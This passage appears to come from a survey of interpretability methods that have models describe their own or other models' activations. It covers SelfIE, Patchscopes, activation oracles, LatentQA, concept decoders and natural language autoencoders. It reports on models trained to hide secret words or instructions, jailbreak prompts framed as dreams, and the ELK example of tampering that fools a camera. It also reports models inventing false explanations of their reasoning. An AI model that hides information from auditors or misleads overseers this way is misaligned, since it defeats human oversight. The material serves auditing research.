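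In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) measured how much this mismatch matters. They made concept vectors for nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, inserted them into Llama-3.1-8B, and checked whether the model's description of each vector was closest to the right topic. Untrained SelfIE got 1.3 percent right, even with six attempts at different strengths. When they trained a linear map to adjust the vectors before insertion, leaving the model unchanged, SelfIE got 94 percent of unseen topics right.

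A much simpler adjustment, which rescales every vector by the same factor and adds the same learned vector b, reached 79 percent. Since b is identical for every topic, it contains no information about which topic to name. So in most cases the activation already contained the information and the model could put it into words, but only once the vector was in a form the model could use. Other researchers trained the verbalizer itself to answer questions about activations.

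The untrained method's failure rate depends heavily on the kind of vector, and it failed less often on directions from sparse autoencoders. Pepper and colleagues had a model write text from the method's descriptions, and the text activated the right direction 30 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for standard automatic labels.

### Purple broccoli

Even if the model can read the vector, it may write what it would have written without it. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli". They took the activation at "broccoli" and put it into the prompt "The color of x is green or purple?", averaging over both orders of the colours. The model often answered "green", even though the faithful answer was "purple".

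They compared nouns for which the model strongly prefers one colour with nouns for which it has no clear preference. Across four small models, the preference lowered faithfulness by 18.84 percent on average, ranging from 11.84 to 28.47 percent. For nouns with a strong preference, the models gave the colour from the sentence 23 to 48 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two colours listed in the prompt. With an open-ended prompt that did not list the colours, the figure was 5 to 18 percent.

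The remedy is to measure the preference and subtract it. The method, called BALOR, runs the target prompt twice, once with the activation and once with the plain word "broccoli", and combines the token scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with activation − α × score with plain word

Suppose the plain word gives "green" a score of 4 and "purple" a score of 1, while the activation gives them 3 and 2.5. "Green" still scores higher with the activation, but its lead shrinks from 3 to 0.5. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 for "green" and 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4 for "purple", so the answer changes to "purple".

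On the colour questions, the more stable version of BALOR raised the share of faithful answers from 39 to 72 percent in Llama-3.2-1B and from 23 to 56 percent in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-2-7B the share reached only 49 percent. The improvements are evidence that many of the activations encoded the unusual colour. But α has to be chosen carefully, because a large value can also turn a small accidental difference into an answer. BALOR also needs a plain word for comparison, and it isn't obvious what that word would be for an activation that encodes a plan or an unspoken step in a calculation.

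A description is least informative when it gives the expected answer. For broccoli, "green" could come from the activation or from the model's general knowledge, whereas "purple" is hard to explain without the activation.

### Asking about a planted thought

With Patchscopes and SelfIE, the model gets no indication that it is describing one of its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models about the manipulation of their activations and asked them to report it. These experiments were first published in October 2025.

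Lindsey first made concept vectors for 50 words by recording the activation just before Claude's answer to "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model and would do so in half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether Claude detected one and, if so, what it was about. The vector was added to Claude's activations from just before this question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise Claude could have inferred the injection from its own writing.

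At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean," and Claude denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the answer, or the text became garbled.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the success rate, since a model that always reported a thought would sometimes be right. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought. To test whether the vectors simply made Claude more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Claude did not say yes more often. Claude might also have claimed a detection because that was the easiest way to bring up the concept.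 Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Claude still succeeded in 18 percent of trials.

Base models, which have had no training as assistants, had a detection rate no higher than their false-alarm rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the ability comes mainly from assistant training. But removing the model's refusal directions improved detection by about 50 percent, so some failures may reflect a trained reluctance to answer.

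Lindsey considers the detection more interesting than the naming, because steered models tend to talk about the planted concept anyway. Translating activations requires the naming, which is less reliable. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment in large open models. The models could often tell that something had happened but could not identify the concept, and they made up guesses such as "apple". Lindsey saw something similar with random vectors at a higher strength. Claude reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no discernible pattern.

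Models that report an injection may only be detecting that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

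Claude's correct answers show that it can sometimes get from an activation to the right word. But Lindsey built each vector from a prompt about one word, and added it at a strength and layer chosen to work well. An ordinary activation is a mixture of many concepts, most of them probably weaker than the added vector. The 20 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Claude could correctly describe its ordinary activations. The same caution applies to the 2026 experiment with "lightning", which planted vectors from the Jacobian lens.

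Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. Claude read a sentence and said what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting the vector only after the answer had no such effect, which suggests Claude's judgement depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. But Claude also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

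## Training models to answer questions about activations, 2024 to 2026

Fine-tuning can teach a model to describe activations, but it needs examples with correct answers, which are hard to obtain. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) created such examples by giving the target model an instruction and then asking about the instruction's effects.

### Questions with known answers

Suppose the instruction is to talk like a pirate. A training example built from it would go like this:

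1. The target model reads the instruction and then a user's message, such as "What should I cook tonight?"
2. The researchers save its activations from a middle layer.
3. The verbalizer, which starts out as a copy of the target model, receives these activations in place of tokens, followed by the question "How will the assistant speak?"
4. Training changes the verbalizer's weights so that the answer, "Like a pirate, with plenty of sailors' slang", becomes more probable.

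The training loss is the usual one for a language model, except that activations replace part of the text:

loss = −Σ log p(next answer token | activations, question, answer so far)

Pan and colleagues used another language model to generate the dataset's 16,732 examples. In some of them, the verbalizer gets activations only from the user's message or the reply, not from the instruction. If it got the instruction's activations, it could learn to copy a word such as "pirate" from the position where it occurs. Activations at the later positions can still contain information about the instruction.

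But the answer comes from the instruction, and the activations may not contain it. For example, the target model may not represent anything about pirates while it reads the word "cook". Training would still reward the verbalizer for answering "pirate", even though it could only guess. *LatentQA* therefore calls the data "pseudo-labeled".

Training a verbalizer this way also covers only one kind of question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists generalisation as one of the method's remaining problems.

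### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mix of tasks, hoping that they would learn to answer arbitrary questions. An oracle's prompt gives the layer that the activations came from and has a question mark as a placeholder for each one, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this review positive?" After the oracle's second layer, the method takes the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder and adds the activation v, scaled to the length of h:

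new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 20) then shrinks to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). An activation of (0, 0.2) would give the same sum, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its size. This lets it accept vectors of any size, including the small differences between two versions of a model, but it can't distinguish a small difference from a large one.

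Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing the vector after the second layer, the size of the oracle's activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

The training set has about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden system prompts, from LatentQA | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
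| Yes/no classification, from seven existing datasets | 336,000 | Answer questions such as "Is this a negative review?" |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Predict the tokens just before or just after the activations |

The third task needs no labels, so more training examples can be made from any collection of text. Training takes little compute by the standards of language models. It took about 10 hours on one GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours for Llama-3.3-70B.

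In all three tasks, the correct answer can be inferred from a text, even if the oracle gets activations from only part of that text. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether an oracle could also report information that exists only in the target model's weights.

### Secret words, invented people and bad advice

Cywiński and colleagues built 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that play the game Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon", but has learned never to say it. Karvonen and colleagues told each model to reveal its word, then gave the activations from this prompt to an oracle with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time. The best earlier method that uses a model's internals, based on the logit lens, found it 4 percent of the time. The prompt doesn't contain the word, and the oracle was trained only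 on activations from the original Gemma.

Those scores come from giving the oracle activations from the whole prompt. Giving it only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better. For an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data, it raised accuracy from 4.4 to 21.6 percent. Karvonen and colleagues note that the best position may be hard to find in a real audit, where the right answers aren't available to check against.

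In another of these tests, Llama-3.3-70B follows an encoded instruction and keeps it secret. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Prompting alone did better than either. The most effective prompt had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

To test for knowledge added by fine-tuning, Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people and shuffled their attributes so that a name gave no clue to the rest. "Ahmed Hassan", for example, might come from Italy and like jollof rice and cricket. They trained each target model on 500 short texts about each person, then had it read only "My name is Ahmed Hassan" while the oracle answered questions such as what the person's favourite food was. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle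 training to about 14 percent with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 percent.

The 14 percent figure is hard to judge because the activations may not contain much more information. The fine-tuned models answered over 80 percent of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55 percent of yes/no versions, which is close to guessing. They seem to have learned the facts in a form that works for some questions but not others. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the fine-tuned models did.

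In the last test, Karvonen and colleagues used the oracle to identify what had changed between two versions of a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice, or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, mixing each equally with ordinary chat. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same harmless request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 read ten of these descriptions and could question both models before it stated the topic of the fine-tuning.

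The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, which means that it identified the topic, such as finance, but not that anything was wrong with the advice. An existing method for reading such differences, which needed tuning for each task, did equally well, and an agent without access to any internals did slightly worse. Only one of the six models behaved badly outside its own topic, so a higher score may not have been possible. The test is good evidence that an oracle can read the topic of fine-tuning from a difference between activations, but little evidence about whether it can detect misalignment.

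### How the results changed with more data

Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles on the LatentQA data alone, and on that data plus the yes/no questions. The full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Because the full mixture is both larger and more varied, they tested the effect of variety separately by training two Qwen3-8B oracles on 400,000 examples each. Nearby-text examples made up 60 percent of one oracle's training data and none of the other's. The first did better on most tests, even though its training data included fewer questions and answers. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

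The benefit was uneven, though. An oracle trained on LatentQA alone was within the margin of error of the best earlier internals-based methods on the tests with secrets. The mixture made no measurable difference for Claude Haiku 3.5 and the invented people. The extra data did make the oracle much less sensitive to the learning rate on a test of whether a model secretly knows the user's gender. On that test, the LatentQA-only oracle scored 91 percent with the best learning rate but only 65 percent with the second best.

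When Karvonen and colleagues added training examples about sparse autoencoder directions, the oracle got much better at describing those directions but hardly improved on the auditing tests. They left these examples out of the final training mixture.

### An answer the target model never worked out

An oracle can also infer things that the target model has not. Anthropic gives the example of a target model whose activations encode several clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might combine the clues itself and answer "Irish". That answer would misrepresent the target model's activations even though the user is Irish. A linear probe is less likely to make this mistake because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

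An oracle also answers only questions someone thinks to ask, whereas a sparse autoencoder can in principle find a concept no one was looking for. Sometimes asking the target model directly is enough. In an informal trial, Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well.

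### Forcing the answer through a list of concepts

If an oracle gives a surprising answer, its user has no easy way to find out what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by restricting what the verbalizer receives. They placed an encoder between the two models, with a dictionary of 32,768 concept vectors. The encoder scores an activation a against every entry, keeps the 16 highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and turns the result back into a vector:

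a′ = W₂ · top16(W₁a + b)

The verbalizer, called the decoder in the paper, receives a′ and the question but never the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer and has to keep whatever is generally useful.

Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads 32 tokens. The encoder compresses the model's activations at the last 16 tokens, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about a user.

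In one test example, the system prompt mentions that the user has male-pattern genetic predispositions, and the user asks about signs of a hormonal imbalance. The decoder is given only the concepts found in the user's message, which doesn't reveal the user's gender, and is asked which gender the assistant is assuming. The relevant concepts have labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", so a reader can see why "male" would be a reasonable answer, even though neither name occurs in the conversation.

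Such a list is most useful when the decoder's answer is unexpected. Llama, for example, often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of cases. Date concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Both findings are consistent with earlier research, which found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

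A second example is less convincing. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of the cases. In 48 of 50 cases, a highly active concept had a label that included legal contexts. But the question suggests self-interest as a possible motive, and most of the requests were for help with crimes, which could activate a legal concept whatever the reason for refusing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly test why Llama refused.

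They also compared the decoder with a LatentQA verbalizer trained on the same data without the encoder. One test used prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, for instance in a story about a dream. The decoder recognised the dangerous act 50 percent of the time on the dream prompts, while every other method did so less than 30 percent of the time. The decoder also named planted concepts much more often than the LatentQA verbalizer or Llama did.

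However, 16 concepts per token don't always convey enough of the information in the activations. On another kind of trick prompt, which splits the dangerous request into separate words, removing the encoder after training more than tripled the decoder's success. But without the encoder, the user loses the list of concepts that explains the answer.

In a further test, the user gave Llama the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever trick. The decoder without the encoder was best at revealing the hint, and the LatentQA verbalizer was a close second. A verbalizer could therefore do well without the encoder's list, at least on this task.

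The learned dictionary isn't clearly better than existing ones. With little training data, its concepts were easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text. With more data, it stopped improving, and a sparse autoencoder that kept 50 concepts per token overtook it. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary also contained more relevant entries for planted concepts. Tracing an answer back to its concepts still depends on automatically generated labels, which have the same weaknesses as other neuron labels.

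### Vague answers and leading questions

People who tried the original oracles on new problems often found them hard to use. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes two main complaints. Many answers are too generic to disprove, and many of the specific ones are false. For example, an oracle may describe hen houses when the model is working on a problem about ice cubes.

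Part of the cause is that oracles aren't trained to say "I don't know". Karvonen and colleagues note that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. A question about "the secret word" implies that there is one, so an oracle will probably name a word even if the target model has none.

The order of the options in a question can also influence the answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. They ask each question twice, with the options in both orders, to correct for a bias towards whichever option comes last.

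Oracles based on Qwen also tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions. In one test of whether they could detect sycophancy, where the target model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Bauer and colleagues then measured how far the score for "Yes" exceeded the score for "No". In random pairs of one sycophantic and one ordinary response, this margin was higher for the sycophantic one 83 percent of the time. The oracle's scores therefore contained information about sycophancy that its written answers did not show. Using the margin in practice still requires some labelled examples to set a threshold.

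The accuracy of an oracle's answers also depends on how many activations it is given. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. The higher score also beat that of Qwen3-8B itself when asked the same question with the full text. The relevant information was probably spread over many tokens. In the earlier Taboo experiment, however, one activation worked better than the whole prompt, so neither choice is reliably better.

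### The revised oracles and AObench

Bauer and colleagues, including Karvonen, suspected that the LatentQA data encouraged both vagueness and guessing, because its answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations. They replaced it with questions about the target model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a passage of this reasoning, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The question must be plausibly answerable from the activations but hard to answer from the text of the first part, since an oracle could otherwise reconstruct that text and answer from it. Sonnet is given only the text, so its judgement of what the activations contain is a guess.

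They made three other changes. The nearby-text task now uses text written by the target model instead of web pages. The oracle reads five neighbouring layers at once, a little past the middle of the network. The injected activation is twice as large relative to the oracle's own vector.

To measure the effect, they built **AObench**, a set of 11 tests. Some are familiar, such as the secret words and invented people. Others ask the oracle to identify numbers in a calculation or to predict the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. One test takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, as they should if it is using more than the words at those positions. Scores are relative to chance, so 0 means no better than guessing:

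| Training recipe, on Qwen3-8B | AObench score |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original with the target model's own text | 0.274 |
| Original with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement, though the score is still low. False statements became more common at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the new questions training the oracle to make more specific claims. The remaining changes then raised the score for avoiding false statements from 68.8 to 84.6 percent, with about six points coming from the stronger injection.

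Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal and see a larger benefit in the oracles being easier to use. They also warn that the language models that grade open answers are unreliable. The same team designed the recipe and the benchmark, so the new oracles may improve less on problems that AObench does not cover.

An auditor can reduce false answers without retraining the oracle by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On a Taboo test where the oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time, this left answers for 19.4 percent of the cases, and 94.3 percent of those were correct. It also discarded more than half of the correct answers. The method would not catch an error that the oracle makes consistently, such as always answering "No".

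Other attempts at improvement failed. Oracles trained on a narrow task usually matched a linear probe but never significantly outperformed it. Bauer and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a language model acting as a judge and rewarding good answers. This improved some results and worsened others, mainly because the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones. They expect better results from oracles that start as natural language autoencoders, which can be trained without anyone writing the correct answers first.

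## Whether a description draws on the activation or on the input text, 2025 and 2026

Bauer and colleagues wanted questions that an oracle could not answer just by reconstructing the input text. Training may do nothing to discourage this shortcut, since reading the text carefully is usually enough to answer correctly.

### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the general problem three years before *LatentQA*. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor works out what a camera will show if the system carries out a plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan could involve tampering with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after it is gone. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering internally, even though the video doesn't show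 it.

One could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. The training examples have to be simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms.
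- The **human simulator** takes the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. When a plan fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel some of the training examples, the simulator has a lower training loss because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues argue that nothing in this method prevents training from producing the simulator, but they don't argue that it would.

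For a verbalizer, the input text takes the place of the video. Given activations h, the two ways of answering are

translator: answer = T(h)

simulator: answer = R(text recovered from h)

If T and R agree on every training example, the loss is the same for both. In *LatentQA* they would often agree, because the correct answers came from a written instruction. The simulator's method, which researchers call **text inversion**, uses the activations only as a copy of the text, so the answer contains no privileged information.

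There is some evidence that activations often contain the information a translator needs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer.

### Answering without any activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (first released in September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) began by checking whether existing benchmarks require activations at all. They took six kinds of fact from the Patchscopes tests, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read a passage that mentioned the subject. A Patchscope and a LatentQA verbalizer, both built from the same Llama model, then answered questions about the subject from the target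 model's activations. For comparison, an ordinary copy of Llama received the passage and the question as text.

With Llama, the copy that saw only text and the LatentQA verbalizer both averaged 64 percent, while the Patchscope averaged 38 percent. With Ministral-8B, the figures were 68, 61 and 27 percent, respectively. The Patchscope results were unstable, and running the Llama experiments in a different order raised the Patchscope average to 49 percent.

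On two of the six tasks, the LatentQA verbalizer did significantly better than the text-only Llama. Privileged information could explain this, but so could the scoring, which counted an answer only if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. LatentQA training teaches a model to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gives the answer.

If the verbalizer and the text-only model score equally, the benchmark can't establish whether the verbalizer used the activation or the input text, because the target, the verbalizer and the text-only model all started with the same general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had compared their Patchscope with linear probes, which also read activations, so their comparison could not have revealed this problem.

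### Rebuilding the text from the activations

A verbalizer never receives the passage, so it can use text inversion, or reconstructing the text from activations, only if the activations preserve the text well enough. Li and colleagues tested this by training a separate copy of Llama to reproduce passages from their layer-15 activations, using passages drawn from a collection of 8.8 million. Given the activations at all token positions, the trained copy reproduced the passages almost word for word, scoring 95 on a standard measure of overlap where 100 is a perfect match.

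They then gave the reconstructed passages to an ordinary Llama, with no activations, and asked the same questions. Accuracy, in percent:

| Fact | LatentQA verbalizer | Llama with the original text | Llama with the reconstructed text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country's currency | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
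| Product's company | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 43 | 42 |

Text inversion could therefore account for most of the verbalizer's performance.

Reconstructing the input text works less well from a single activation, which is all a Patchscope gets. The best inverter reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", keeping the structure but losing the key name. Answers based on these reconstructions matched or beat the Patchscope on three tasks and fell well short on the other three. But the scoring still allowed the Patchscope one attempt at each of 32 target layers. When Li and colleagues allowed it only one source layer and one target layer, the answers based on reconstructions did better on five of the six tasks.

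These results establish that the activations contain enough of the input text for a simulator to succeed. They don't show whether a given verbalizer works as a simulator, and testing that requires cases where the text and the target model's knowledge lead to different answers.

### Facts that only the target model has learned

Li and colleagues created such cases by inventing 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on 500 short texts about each person. In one version, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In a shuffled version, the same names have other people's attributes. Karvonen and colleagues later rebuilt this test for their oracles.

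Suppose the target model has learned from the shuffled version that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, while the verbalizer has never come across him. The target reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer has to complete "The country of origin for x". Its reply depends on where the country comes from:

| Source of the country | Expected reply |
| --- | --- |
| The learned fact, encoded in the target's activations | France |
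| The name in the activations, combined with the verbalizer's general knowledge | Pakistan |
| A guess that ignores the activations | The same country for every name |

The LatentQA verbalizer's answers mostly fit the second row. Given activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, it answered with the country the target had learned 3 percent of the time and the country that suited the name 94 percent of the time. The pattern was the same but weaker for music, sport and board games. For sport, 8 percent of the answers matched what the target had learned and 36 percent matched the original attribute.

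The Patchscope scored higher on the shuffled facts, with 24 percent for sports and 27 percent for board games, but most of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses from a short list of popular sports and games. It again had 32 attempts per question, and an ordinary Llama with 32 attempts and no activations got 19 percent on both.

A third version used only made-up names and attributes. Gravos Brixuna, for example, comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. When prompted directly, the target recalled 50 to 92 percent of these facts, depending on the attribute. Both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes.

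The score of zero is less informative than it looks, because a correct answer would have required the verbalizer to spell out from a vector a word it had never seen, such as "Zephyrball". Karvonen and colleagues used the shuffled version for their own test partly because its vocabulary is familiar to the models.

A more serious uncertainty in both versions is that the fact may not have been in the activations. Nothing in "My name is Mohammad Aziz" particularly calls for his country, and the target might retrieve "France" only when a question requires it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a larger set of 200 made-up people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. On people outside the probes' training data, accuracy ranged from 18 to 38 percent. If ten values were equally common, guessing would give 10 percent, so the probes found only a weak trace. A perfect translator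 might therefore have recovered little, but it would not have answered "Pakistan."

The clearest evidence that verbalizers supply their own facts comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues reversed the set-up. They taught a verbalizer about the made-up people and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had learned nothing about them. Those activations could not encode which sport Gravos Brixuna plays, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA verbalizer scored 27 percent and the Patchscope 37 percent. When the target model had learned the facts and the test used people new to the verbalizer, the averages were 24 and 35 percent.

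A verbalizer's answer can also come from the question. For a passage about a New Zealand coin, Li and colleagues added to the question that the currency "must be" the shekel, and the LatentQA verbalizer answered that it was.

Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer may need to have learned the same facts as its target. Their results show that, for the small models and simple questions they tested, a correct answer isn't evidence that the verbalizer has access to the target's knowledge. The results don't rule out such access in general, and later experiments with better controls found some.

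### Evidence that the text cannot explain

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered some of the shuffled facts, and in the open models they did so more often than an untrained verbalizer. The text contained only a name, so text inversion can't explain the improvement. Better guessing could explain part of it, and running the same trained oracles without activations would show how much.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", as in the Taboo test. Each copy read the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and a verbalizer trained only on the original model described the activations. Where the text was identical for all three copies, the descriptions included the copy's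 own word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The text and the verbalizer were the same for all three, so the difference must have come from the copies' activations.

This test is about as clean as one can be, but the secret words may be unusually easy to read from the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow topic strongly shifts a model's activations, even when it reads random text. Adding that shift to the activations makes the model write text resembling its training data. The developers of the original Taboo models made 90 percent of the training data ordinary chat to limit this effect.

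Word-hiding models also give a reason to doubt that a verbalizer should share its target's knowledge. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that an oracle trained on top of such a model was very poor at recovering the model's hidden word, possibly because the oracle inherited the training against saying it.

Results on ordinary models are weaker. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3-32B logic and maths problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They had the model process the same neutral phrase in both cases, for example "That means we only need to". The oracle received activations from this phrase alone and had to say whether the model lacked information. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and never identified what was missing.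 The activations at those tokens may not have encoded the difference, and a probe could have checked whether they did.

In another experiment, they edited the model's earlier reasoning so that it would reconsider for a different reason, but they didn't change the tokens whose activations the oracle received. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all 8, it restated a keyword from just before those tokens, as expected if it relied on text inversion.

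The oracle did better when Jakkli and colleagues changed the activations directly. They added a "pirate" vector too weak to noticeably alter the model's writing. A language model that read the output found nothing odd, but the oracle detected the change. So the oracle can pick up information that isn't in the text, at least when researchers add it to the activations.

### When the text would have been enough

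A description can be useful even when its content could be inferred from the text. The spider prompt, for example, doesn't show at which layer or position the model has represented the spider. Li and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that the old benchmarks can still measure whether an activation retains information about the input. But the description has to be faithful to the activation, and a simulator could mention the spider whether or not the model had represented one.

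Descriptions may also help someone search a long transcript. Torrielli and colleagues looked at user messages with a malicious instruction hidden among ordinary data. Descriptions of positions inside the instruction mentioned the threat 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of positions elsewhere in the same message. However, the instruction was also visible in the text, and each description takes about 130 tokens to generate. Bauer and colleagues likewise admit that reading the model's written reasoning often gives the same insight as using an oracle. They expect oracles to be most useful when a model does much of its work without writing it down.

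### What a sound test needs

A test that claims to find privileged information needs at least four things:

1. A text-only baseline. A capable model should get everything the target read and the same question, with enough space to answer and as many attempts as the verbalizer.
2. A run of the same verbalizer without activations. This can change the conclusion: on topics that Qwen censors, Jakkli and colleagues found that the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, because it was itself a fine-tuned Qwen and already had the facts. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this check for all future evaluations.
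3. Cases in which the text stays the same and the target's internal state differs. The score should count how often the description fits the wrong state as well as the right one.
4. Independent evidence, such as a probe or an intervention, that the information is in the activations supplied. Without it, a failure could be the fault of either the verbalizer or the test.

The text-only baseline requires the least work of these and should come first, because if it performs as well as the verbalizer, there is no privileged information left to explain. Fine-tuning is the usual way to make the target's state differ from what the text suggests, but it leaves artificial traces. To avoid them, Li and colleagues propose using a target model with a later training cutoff than the verbalizer, so that the target has learned about real events that the verbalizer has not.

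## Natural language autoencoders, May 2026

Training an oracle requires correct answers, and researchers can't be sure that the activations contain them. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a way to train a verbalizer without correct answers. The verbalizer describes an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

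An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a restricted form. That form is a short list of dictionary directions in a sparse autoencoder and a few paragraphs of English in a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently built a closely related system at about the same time as Anthropic's team.

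### From vector to text and back

The target model stays frozen throughout, and both halves of the NLA start from copies of it.

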